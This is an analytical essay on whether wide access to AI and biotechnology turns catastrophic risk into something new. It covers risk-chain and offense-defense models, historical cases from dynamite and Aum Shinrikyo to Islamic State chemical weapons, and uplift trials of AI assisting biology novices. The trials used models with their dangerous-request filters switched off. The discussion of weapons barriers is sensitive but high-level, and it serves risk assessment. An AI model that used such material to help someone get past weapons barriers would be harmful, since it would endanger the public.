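Defence enters the model only by lowering E, since a person whose weapon no longer works is no longer counted. Sotos doubts that E would stay at zero for long. A new kind of attack may appear each time defenders learn to stop an old one, and a remedy has to be developed, manufactured, distributed and used before the harm takes hold. These worries are reasonable, but they concern only whether a defence works completely or not at all. The formula cannot represent a defence that makes an attack much less harmful without stopping it.

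### Many steps that must all succeed

In Sotos's model, people have either the whole capability or none of it, but in practice most would-be attackers would have part of it and fail at some step. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether the greater biological danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the handful with a lot.

One model uses a risk chain, in which an attacker must succeed at every one of several independent steps. Actors' power follows a power law, so there might, for example, be a tenth as many actors at each tenfold increase in power. The chance of success at a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for very weak actors to near certainty for the strongest, with the steepest rise in the middle. If an actor has a chance s of succeeding at each of N equally hard steps, the chance of completing the chain is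 s^N. Multiplying that by the number of actors at each level of power shows which levels successful attacks are most likely to come from.

According to *Who Should We Fear More*, the perpetrator of an attack is likely to be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as attacks come to require fewer steps, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source.

To use invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of success at every step, ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance, and every actor tries once.

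| Steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

Going from six steps to four raises the total number of successes from 5.3 to 7.6, and a government that watched only the ten strong actors would still be watching most of the danger. At three steps, the weak actors account for more than half of the successes. At two, they account for more than nine in ten, so the same government would miss most of the danger. Each removal of a step is the same sort of change, but the later ones also change which group poses most of the danger.

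A similar calculation for a single attacker shows that a tool can help more by improving every step than by making one step certain. An attacker who faces seven steps, with a 50 per cent chance at each, has a 0.8 per cent chance of completing them all. A tool that makes one step certain raises that chance to 1.6 per cent. A tool that lifts every step to 90 per cent brings it to 48 per cent, about sixty times the original figure. This supports Amodei's worry about interactive help, because a good adviser might improve the odds at every step that depends on advice, whereas a single fact may settle one step.

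These figures assume that the steps are independent for a given actor. If the 50 per cent average instead arose because half of all attackers could do every step and the other half could do none, half would complete the chain, rather than 0.8 per cent. Sandberg and Nelson partly allow for this by giving powerful actors better odds at every step in their model. An attacker who notices each failure and can try each step up to three times would succeed 39 per cent of the time, without any improvement in skill. Time, money and the need for secrecy limit how often anyone can try again, so a tool that makes it easier to try again after a failure could matter as much as one that makes failures rarer.

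Steps are also unlikely to be equally hard, and Sandberg and Nelson find that when they aren't, the hardest one is the main limit. Suppose that six steps each have a 90 per cent chance of success and a seventh has a 1 per cent chance. The chance of completing all seven is then about 0.5 per cent. Making the six easy steps certain only roughly doubles that, to 1 per cent, while raising the hard step to 10 per cent multiplies it by ten.

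Michael Montague, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thinks biology has such a step. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he argues that nobody can calculate from a new organism's design how it will spread in the world, because spread depends mostly on the surroundings. Someone would have to find out through slow, expensive tests and repeat them after each change. He estimates that this is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He thinks better AI would not remove the difficulty, because it would still lack the necessary data about the world.

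If Montague is right, lone actors can be ruled out as a source of catastrophic risk, however many there are, and so can accidents by well-meaning researchers. That leaves organisations with both money and a wish to do harm. He thinks states mostly have easier ways to fight, so he worries most about mid-sized groups such as Aum Shinrikyo. He would put less effort into controlling access to laboratory tools and more into intelligence work, because a large testing programme is hard to hide.

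Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson. He reads them as saying that small actors pose most of the danger, but they find that powerful actors are the more likely perpetrators unless the chain becomes short, and they already say that the hardest step dominates. So he disagrees with them more about which figures to put in the model than about how it works.

Montague supports his figures with an argument but no measurements. The argument covers only organisms that are new to science, because he thinks doctors would recognise a known one and have some idea how to respond. COVID-19 was new, and his comparison with a familiar disease is fair, but a known disease can still do great harm when the response is slow. He allows that agriculture may be an exception, since farms are uniform and more predictable than wild surroundings. He also answers the objection that an attacker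 might skip the testing, saying that such an attempt would very probably fail. I expect that is true of any one attempt, but widespread access increases the number of attempts, so the chance that at least one succeeds may not be small.

### Who gets there first

Neither model includes calendar time. New capabilities are usually expensive at first and cheap later, so governments and large firms can afford them first. That gives defenders time to prepare, and the amount of time can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

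Suppose the cost of a capability halves every T years, and a government can spend B on it while a small actor can spend b. The government can then afford the capability T × log₂(B/b) years before the small actor, which is the halving time multiplied by the number of halvings between the two budgets. If costs halve every two years and the government has 100,000 times the budget of a lone actor, its lead is about 33 years. Its lead over a sect with a hundredth of its budget is about 13 years. If costs halve every six months, these leads shrink to about eight and three years. Doubling the government's budget adds only one halving time to its lead, so the lead depends much more on how fast costs fall than on the size of the government's budget.

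The first developer's lead can vanish sooner. Much of its spending goes on finding out what works, and others can learn this at once from a leak or a publication. When a developer releases an open-weight model, for instance, a small group can get the product of a very large budget just by downloading it.

A lead can also last without protecting anyone. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two such cases. In the first, a field approaches a performance ceiling. Once the best possible tool is only slightly better than the one everybody has, safety depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. In the second, attack is easier than defence. For example, a very good protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

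Then there is the possibility that defenders waste the time. A 13-year lead is worth nothing if nobody builds the vaccine factory.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, imagines a philanthropist whose grants make science more productive. People become healthier and richer, but an advance that lets individuals engineer dangerous viruses also comes sooner. If AI or something else would have supplied a defence later anyway, the grants lengthen the period in which people can attack and nobody can stop them.

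Clancy calls the dangerous period the "time of perils" and models it as a sudden jump in yearly risk at some date. He then compares the harm with the historical benefits of science for income and health. Leaving aside the end of civilisation, faster science is still worth having in his model if the new dangers kill less than roughly 0.15 per cent of people each year, or about 12 million of the eight billion now alive. He finds that the available forecasts of these deaths are well below that threshold.

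The answer is much less clear if civilisation could end, because it then depends on how much the long-run future is worth and whose forecasts to believe. Clancy estimates that the domain experts' figure for yearly extinction risk is 140 times that of the superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-term questions.

Speed does not always favour the attacker. Clancy describes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a larger economy brings more danger each year, but a society also spends more on safety as it gets richer. Faster growth could then reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. With invented figures, a 1 per cent yearly risk that lasts 30 years adds up to 26 per cent, while a 2 per cent yearly risk that lasts ten years adds up to 18 per cent. The total falls only if faster growth makes society safe sooner. If the dangerous period lasts 30 years either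 way, doubling the yearly risk raises the total to 45 per cent.

Clancy's sudden jump would look like a change in kind on a graph, but it is one of his assumptions. His model helps estimate how much harm such a jump would do, but it gives no independent reason to expect one.

### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Widespread access gives defenders new tools as well. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, show that the balance between attackers and defenders often changes even when both gain at the same rate.

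*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Garfinkel and Dafoe hold the ratio of the two investments constant, let both grow and ask whether the attacker does better or worse. Earlier writers often described the balance as a fixed ratio, which implies that this growth makes no difference. If an attacker needed 3 million dollars to overcome a defence that cost 1 million, the balance was 3:1, and 6 million would overcome 2 million.

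In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws, growth in both sides' resources first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels of investment, the defender leaves gaps that extra resources help the attacker find. At high levels, few gaps remain. Similarly, a wall along a whole border protects far more than twice as well as a wall along half of it, because an enemy can walk round the end of the shorter wall. France's Maginot Line covered only part of the country's eastern border, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the French defence would have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources.

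A toy example, again with invented numbers, shows the same pattern. A program has ten hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently and with equal skill. The attacker gets in by finding any flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker gets in about 9 per cent of the time. This rises to 94 per cent when each side's chance is 50 per cent, and falls back to about 9 per cent when it is 99 per cent. Although the two sides are always evenly matched, improving both sides' tools makes the program less safe until each has a 50 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, and safer after that.

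The favourable result assumes that companies invest enough to keep up with attackers, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out. If the attacker in the toy example reaches 95 per cent while the defender stays at 5, a break-in is practically certain. The paper contrasts organisations that lag behind in computer security with firms that already pay for the best protection. Widespread access could therefore make the best-defended targets safer and the worst-defended ones much less safe.

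It also requires a fixed number of gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that their conditions probably do not hold for missile defence, though they may hold for defence against swarms of drones. Biology is a harder case because, if Sotos is right that new kinds of attack can keep appearing and that each needs its own remedy, new gaps open while the defender is closing the old ones. Montague argues instead that biotechnology favours defence in the long run, because defensive tools can improve without any obvious limit, while the difficulty of an attacker's early steps can't fall below zero. That is true, but an early step with no difficulty left no longer protects anyone, so his optimism depends on the one hard step remaining hard.

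*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who is out for profit. As the defender spends more, the attacker first spends more too, then spends less, and finally gives up at a level of defence the paper calls the "Price of Deterrence". This is a real threshold that comes out of a smooth calculation, and it favours the defender. But it exists because the attacker wants to make money, so it offers no protection from somebody who doesn't care about the cost.

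*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much the attacker and the defender each gain from a little more AI. In its model, attackers' AI also weakens existing defences, and a defender who has built more has more to lose. This counts against the idea that a defender who builds enough will eventually be secure. However, the comparison only shows who gains more from the next small investment, not how the contest will end.

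The phrase "favours offence" can mean several things, including how much each side has to spend, how much damage follows and how difficult an attack is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is very useful to ask which side has the advantage, since the aim in either case is to push the balance towards defence. For catastrophic risk, the amount of damage matters most. A technology could make successful attacks more common but still lower catastrophic risk by limiting the damage the worst possible attack could do.

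### What the mathematics settles

Even if costs fall steadily, the risk may not rise steadily. In the seven-step example, suppose a better tool doubles the number of people who try and raises their chance at each step from 50 to 60 per cent. Each person's chance of completing all seven steps rises from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent, and the expected number of successes rises about sevenfold. That increase would pass the threshold test, although the calculation contains no sudden jump.

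The formula can just as easily give the opposite result. If the tool brings in twice as many people, but their chance of succeeding at each step falls to 45 per cent because the newcomers are less able, the expected number of successes drops slightly. If Montague's hard step exists, the starting number might be too small for even a sevenfold rise to matter. People who accept the same formula can therefore disagree about whether wider access changes the risk in kind.

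They disagree about the inputs, some of which are easier to estimate than others. Researchers can measure how often beginners complete a harmless laboratory task with and without a tool, which gives some idea of the odds of success at a single step. They can also check whether defenders are spending the money. P is much harder to estimate because the people it describes are rare and have strong reasons to hide. So few of them have ever had the means to act that their past behavior is weak evidence of what they would do with better means.

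## What history shows about the spread of dangerous capabilities

No one has observed what a very large number of people do when they have the means to cause a catastrophe. But in a few well-documented cases, a dangerous technology spread or private individuals worked hard to get one. For each case, we can ask what was available to people, what they tried, what happened and what kept it from being worse.

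### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for use in mining and construction. It was cheap, small enough to carry in a bag, and usable with little training. Russian revolutionaries, Irish nationalists and anarchists in many countries soon used it against politicians, police and the public. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin counted 1,291 reported bombings, the vast majority within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives (Hammes, *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, 2020, a review of her book *Power to the People*). Supply clearly mattered, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the factories stood in industrial regions, which also had more radicals and more targets.

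Anarchist attacks killed few people. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counts at least 160 deaths and about 500 injuries from anarchist bombs, guns and daggers outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, or fewer than five deaths a year. A bomb in Barcelona's opera house killed 20 people in 1893, according to *Overland* magazine. A bomb on Wall Street in 1920 killed 30 people according to Hammes, or 40 according to a review of Hammes's book in *Small Wars Journal*, and no terrorist attack in the United States killed more until the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Dynamite let almost anyone cause a large explosion in a crowded place, but the size of the explosion was limited by how much dynamite they could bring.

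Russia was the exception. Political killers murdered about 4,000 people there in 1906 and 1907, and Jensen cites an estimate that anarchists were responsible for at least half. Russians had the same explosives and pistols as everyone else, but they were living through an insurrection in which the central government had temporarily collapsed. The technology therefore cannot explain why their death toll was so much higher.

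Governments responded with new laws and new policing. Britain, Germany, Austria and Belgium all passed laws against the criminal use of explosives between 1883 and 1886. London's police set up the Special Branch, and in 1898 diplomats and police officials met in Rome for what Jensen calls the first international gathering against terrorism. Hammes, following Cronin, thinks regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while the United States failed to regulate and suffered until it addressed the social causes. Jensen gives more credit to addressing those causes, in Europe as well as the United States. In Britain, a large trade union movement gave discontented workers a better alternative and impressed some of the French anarchists who had fled there. He thinks careful police intelligence helped and heavy-handed repression made matters worse.

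Like cars, dynamite passes the control test and fails the ceiling test. It also gives a rough idea of how often people misuse a destructive tool once it is easy to get. If Cronin's count covers the whole campaign from 1867 to 1934, there were about 19 bombings a year, or one a year for every 90 million people then alive. The rate among people who could get dynamite was higher, and many bombers wanted only to kill a particular official or frighten an employer, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people want mass death. Still, the world might not survive 19 serious attempts a year to start a pandemic, even though it can tolerate that many bombings.

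### A bomb on paper

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon of "militarily significant" power using only published literature and unclassified technical help. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because American officials were worried about how many countries might follow France, the fourth to test a bomb. President Kennedy had warned of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

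The National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified files on the project and describes how carefully the laboratory kept secrets from the three men. The committee that oversaw them communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions could not give anything away. The men finished their design after three years and took it through a hypothetical test in April 1967. James Frank, a senior weapons designer, then told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

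Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks people often go too far by citing the experiment as proof that there are no nuclear secrets left. Censors removed nearly everything in the report that would show whether the design was sound. According to the surviving fragments of an internal critique, Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the young physicists' figures, and the physicists' confidence was unwarranted. Frank's remark is a recollection from decades later. The State Department did call the design workable in a 1967 notice, so the evidence is mixed. Frank also suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

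Even with a perfect design, a country would still have had most of the work to do. The laboratory estimated that an imaginary small country would need a plutonium production plant costing about 60 million dollars, with several hundred staff and running costs of about 10 million dollars a year. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons today, well short of the 15 or 20 Kennedy warned of. The spread of design knowledge hardly changed that number because fissile material was scarce.

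The physicists said, however, that knowing a bomb could be built gave them a large advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. That information takes only a few words to convey, and nobody can take it back. Wellerstein also points out that the laboratory set a military standard, whereas a terrorist might be satisfied with a much weaker explosion. The experiment tested what a government could do, so it is weak evidence of what a terrorist would need to know.

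### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten Armageddon. No other private group has combined money, expertise and an apocalyptic motive to the same degree.

The Aum sect made the nerve agent sarin and used it three times within a year. The first attack, on the leader of a rival religious group in March 1994, failed and contaminated the attackers, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The second, in Matsumoto that June, killed eight people by the current count. The third, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killed 14 people, twelve that day and two later, and injured nearly 6,000, according to The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025). For years the death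 toll was usually given as 13. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that Aum killed 27 people in all, in more than a dozen attacks.

Aum also tried repeatedly between 1990 and 1995 to use biological agents but, as far as anyone knows, never made anyone ill with them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of why it failed, drawing on interviews with key members of the sect, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the difficulties the sect had in both programmes. When Danzig presented the first edition, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports the study's conclusion that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological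 ones.

Aum Shinrikyo comes close to passing the actors test, since threats would not have deterred it and it made a type of weapon previously held by states. But it was a single rich organisation, not an example of widespread access, and the weapon it made could not spread from one victim to the next. Most readers reasonably find the case reassuring because Aum achieved so little with so many resources, though one failure is better evidence about Aum than about the next group. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the sect's failed biological programme a key data point because there are so few others.

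### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax to journalists and members of the US Congress. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The letters contained the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great", and many officials at first thought they were a follow-up to the 11 September attacks. The FBI eventually concluded that Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom Amodei mentions, had acted alone. He died in 2008 before any trial, so no court has tested the case against him.

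If the FBI is right, the 2001 anthrax letters came from one of America's leading anthrax specialists, who had access to secure laboratories. In that case, wider access to knowledge played no part in the attack. Vetting had failed in a small group of trusted people, which is a familiar problem with familiar remedies. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the letters killed. This difference helps explain why most terrorists have kept to guns.

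The five deaths don't show what an expert could do, though. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, whose critique comes up below, count three confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents against people: the letters, Aum's attempts, and an Oregon cult's contamination of salad bars in 1984, which made about 750 people ill and killed nobody. They describe all three as small-scale and intended more to cause panic and disruption than to kill many people. That seems right for the letters and the salad bars, but it fits Aum less well, given what its leader wanted.

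The reaction to the letters did far more harm than the letters themselves. The letters helped persuade President Bush and his advisers that terrorists were about to use weapons of mass destruction, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq on the false belief that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might give them to terrorists. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,000 American service members. Anyone who warns of a new kind of danger should consider how much harm a mistaken warning can do.

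### The Islamic State

The war also helped create al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later became the Islamic State. Between late 2006 and mid-2007, the group set off a series of bombs meant to spread chlorine, a common water-treatment chemical. People died in the blasts, but apparently not from the gas. American forces hunted down many of the people responsible.

Its successor, the Islamic State, had far greater resources. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, and over the years it recruited about 40,000 people from abroad. It used chlorine devices dozens of times. Between 2015 and 2017 it also produced mustard agent, a chemical weapon that European armies had used on a large scale in the First World War. Even with territory, money and a century of other people's experience to draw on, it only reached concentrations well below what those armies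 had in 1917.

The Islamic State was under attack for most of that time, and perhaps its leaders saw little point in improving mustard agent when ordinary explosives and rifles served them well. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show how much lack of skill was to blame, but the group's use of drones offers a useful comparison. According to Hammes, in 2017 it adapted cheap commercial drones and flew 70 missions in a single day, which nearly halted the Iraqi army's movements. The fighters didn't need to know how to design a stable aircraft because the manufacturer had already done that, whereas they had to do the skilled work of making mustard agent themselves.

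### Home biology

In 2003 the physicist and biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson wrote in an article on the spread of biological technologies that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". Five years later, another writer imagined a world where practically anybody of average intelligence could create novel organisms in a garage. Such fears centred on synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, and on amateurs who had begun experimenting outside universities. In 2008 an official US commission said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, but no mass-casualty attack of that sort took place.

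In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) argued that synthetic biology was not "deskilling" biology. They listed five "myths", by which they meant misleading assumptions: that synthetic biology makes biology easy for terrorists, that amateur biologists could supply terrorists with tools and know-how, that cheap DNA puts dangerous agents within terrorists' reach, that designers could produce radically new pathogens, and that terrorists want mass casualties. They said they were not denying the threat.

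Jefferson and colleagues mainly objected that policymakers counted materials and information but overlooked tacit knowledge, which they divided into three kinds. The first is knowledge people could write down but never do. The second is manual skill, which has to come from practice. The third belongs to a team, whose members know things together that none of them knows alone. The paper drew on studies of undergraduates in an annual synthetic biology competition. Even with help from professors, the teams went through many cycles of failed experiments, and one student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. An amateur group in Manchester found that the hardest part of one simple exercise was pipetting a tiny amount of liquid.

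Professionals depend on unwritten skill too. In 2002 a university team alarmed many people by assembling a working poliovirus from published genetic data and mail-order DNA. The social scientist Kathleen Vogel later interviewed the researchers and found that an essential step had depended on craft skill that the published method didn't mention. Jefferson and colleagues also noted that the price of made-to-order genes had barely fallen in the six years since 2008. If the price had halved every 15 months, the rate Hendrycks and colleagues give for gene synthesis, it would have fallen about 28-fold over that period.

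Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Experienced members of the Manchester group said it had taken them weeks to learn to use a pipette properly, but that is a short time for someone prepared to plot for years. Hobbyists and students also have other demands on their time. Jefferson and colleagues relied on their own long involvement in the field, a selection of documents and a workshop with 23 experts, so they had no measurements of how far a determined beginner could get. They also acknowledged that scholars like them tend to stress the complexity of science because it shows that their expertise is needed.

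### Why government programmes struggled

Better evidence comes from programmes that had plenty of experts. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, examined the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum biological weapons programmes in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. *Book review*, a blog essay about the book, sets out her argument that these programmes achieved little for the money because their organisations neither kept nor shared tacit knowledge.

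Secrecy caused much of the damage by scattering the work over isolated sites, stopping scientists from talking to colleagues in other divisions and forcing managers to take results on trust. Authoritarian leadership made things worse because researchers who feared punishment invented results, and their superiors could not tell. The American programme was comparatively open, and its scientists produced dozens of vaccines and several kinds of safety equipment that laboratories still use. But about a dozen agencies shared control of it, its scientists rarely worked closely with the military, and according to Ouagrham-Gormley it ended after 27 years without a working weapon.

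Knowledge that exists only in people can also disappear. In the late 1990s, American officials discovered that nobody knew how to make one of the materials in their nuclear warheads anymore. The people who had made it were long retired, and the documents were inadequate. Developing a substitute took nine years and $70 million.

The blogger accepts most of this, partly from experience. As a student with equipment, internet access and weekly help from someone who did the work professionally, the blogger spent five months failing to grow cells by a method that laboratories everywhere use daily. But the blogger also raises a case that the book leaves out, the Japanese army's attacks on Chinese cities with plague and other diseases before and during the Second World War. The blogger puts the deaths at between 200,000 and 600,000. The range is wide because it is hard to separate deliberate outbreaks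 from the other epidemics of a war. The blogger suggests several reasons for the high toll, including stable leadership, generous resources and a willingness to use weapons that were far from perfect.

That last reason matters for private attackers. When Ouagrham-Gormley says that a programme failed, she usually means that it did not produce a weapon an army could rely on. Someone who only wants to kill, and doesn't much care whom, could accept a far less reliable weapon. Wellerstein makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. Still, a state with an army and years to practise carried out the Japanese attacks, while Aum, which did not need a weapon of military standard, failed to make anyone ill with its biological weapons.

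### How far the past is a guide

Aum and the Islamic State are the most informative cases because both had money and wanted to use terrible weapons. They tried and did badly, so the difficulty of the work must have protected people to some extent. Batalis suggests that most people who can carry out a biological attack don't want to, which may well be true of biologists in general but can't explain these two groups' poor results. Policing also protected people. American forces pursued the chlorine bombers, and the US government spent more than 70 billion dollars on civilian biodefence in the dozen or so years after 2001.

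If those obstacles stay in place, the record supports the view that wider access only speeds up the risk. Better information would lead to more attempts, somewhat more competent ones, and perhaps more attacks like the one in Tokyo. Olvera takes roughly this position in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. She grants that AI helps with research and planning but thinks the physical work still takes practical skill, proper equipment and repeated testing. Secrecy makes the work harder, because it is risky to call a technician to a hidden laboratory when a machine breaks down.

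By 2026 some writers on terrorism were drawing a more worrying conclusion from the same history. They agreed that the warnings after 2001 had been hype and that terrorists had produced only crude weapons. But they attributed this to very high barriers to entry, which they argued AI and synthetic biology might now lower. They pointed to a program from Stanford University that had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people, and to research showing that engineering was the most common subject among terrorists who had been to university. They also thought the new warnings more credible because leaders of AI companies, not politicians, were making them.

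The explanation is sound, but some of the support for it is weak. Company leaders have interests of their own, even if these differ from the interests of a government that wants a war. Aum's scientists had the education, but they failed at biology because they lacked practical skill and a well-run organisation, neither of which an engineering degree would have supplied. The argument therefore depends on whether new tools can provide what earlier groups lacked, which no survey of terrorists' degrees can show.

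There is a problem with taking comfort from this history. The stronger the evidence from Jefferson and colleagues and from Ouagrham-Gormley that the need for tacit knowledge has kept people safe, the more protection would be lost if a machine supplied that knowledge. The best evidence that wider access only speeds up catastrophic risk is therefore also evidence that the risk could change in kind if this barrier fell.

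In every case in this section, some barrier limited the harm. Almost anyone could get dynamite, but it only damaged the area around the explosion. The Livermore physicists had a bomb design but no plutonium. Aum and the Islamic State lacked skill, and the anthrax in the letters does not pass from person to person. None of the private attackers described here released anything that could start a pandemic, which is the case that matters most for the ceiling test. So we can't infer from this history what would happen if very many people could release such a thing.

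The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of a private group carrying out a mass-casualty biological attack had been 2 per cent a year since the Tokyo attack, thirty years without one would still have been slightly more likely than not. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of thirty years without an attack would have been only about 4 per cent. The record therefore suggests that the most alarming estimates from the early 2000s were too high, but it is still consistent with a risk that most people would find intolerable.

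The damage done by small groups has also grown, though Kelly's remark to Hanson's readers might suggest that it stayed flat. Among the worst attacks mentioned here, the one in Barcelona killed 20 people, the one on Wall Street killed 30 or 40, and the Oklahoma City bomb killed 168. The hijackers of 2001, who had an organisation behind them, killed nearly 3,000. Four famous attacks are too few to establish a trend, and nothing since 2001 has come close to that toll. But the biggest jump came from an unexpected use of ordinary airliners. Cronin finds this typical of violent groups, which seldom use the newest technology. They prefer weapons that are cheap, simple, and easy to carry and hide, and they adapt products that are already common.

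Biological weapons have never met that description, which is a good reason why so few groups have tried them. They might come to meet it, as drones did once manufacturers had built the difficult part into the machine. Ouagrham-Gormley writes that expertise and organisation will remain critical barriers unless future technologies make biological materials predictable and controllable. The blogger agrees, but replies that synthetic biologists are trying to do exactly this. Jefferson and colleagues suggest tracking the field's progress by working out which laboratory tasks a robot could perform reliably and which still need craft skill.

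A tool could also help someone avoid some barriers without removing them. Many of the failures that Ouagrham-Gormley describes are failures of large secret organisations, in which frightened subordinates lie and departments can't share information. A lone actor with a very capable AI assistant wouldn't have these problems, but would have nobody to demonstrate laboratory skills such as pipetting in person. The blogger proposed watching amateur biologists to find out how much of a barrier this still is.

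## What controlled trials show about how much tools help novices

The risk-chain model needs figures for how often a beginner succeeds at each step with and without a tool. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure these success rates with AI models as the tool, mostly in biology.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. The control group can use the internet but no AI, and the other group can use both. The control group's results let researchers estimate how many people would succeed without AI. Random assignment makes it likely that the groups are similar in talent, motivation and earlier training, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

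Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a harmless stand-in task. Volunteers might do laboratory work that needs similar skills but yields a safe product, or write a plan that no one carries out. The researchers state the endpoint, the result that counts as success, before they see any data. If they could choose afterwards from twenty possible measures, at least one would quite likely favour the AI by chance. In better trials, the people who score the work don't know which volunteers had AI.

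*Uplift* is a slightly misleading word for what these trials measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using it as a main label because it implies improvement, and a model that gives confident but wrong advice can make people do worse.

The first trials used only written plans. In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI's 2024 trial compared GPT-4 with the internet alone for 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by less than one point on a ten-point scale, which was too little to rule out chance.

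### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the largest trial of physical laboratory work so far, 153 novices worked at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of them, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

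Most of the Active Site participants were undergraduates, and half had studied biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main methods. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were measuring tiny amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together they simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The outcome measured was whether a participant completed the middle three tasks, which the researchers called the core sequence.

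Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or gave them a written method. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

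Specialists and forecasters had expected about 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial provides little evidence about moderate effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did better on some other measures. About 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

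After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, having no effect, or making them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed, but they count against a fivefold benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the endpoint they had fixed in advance.

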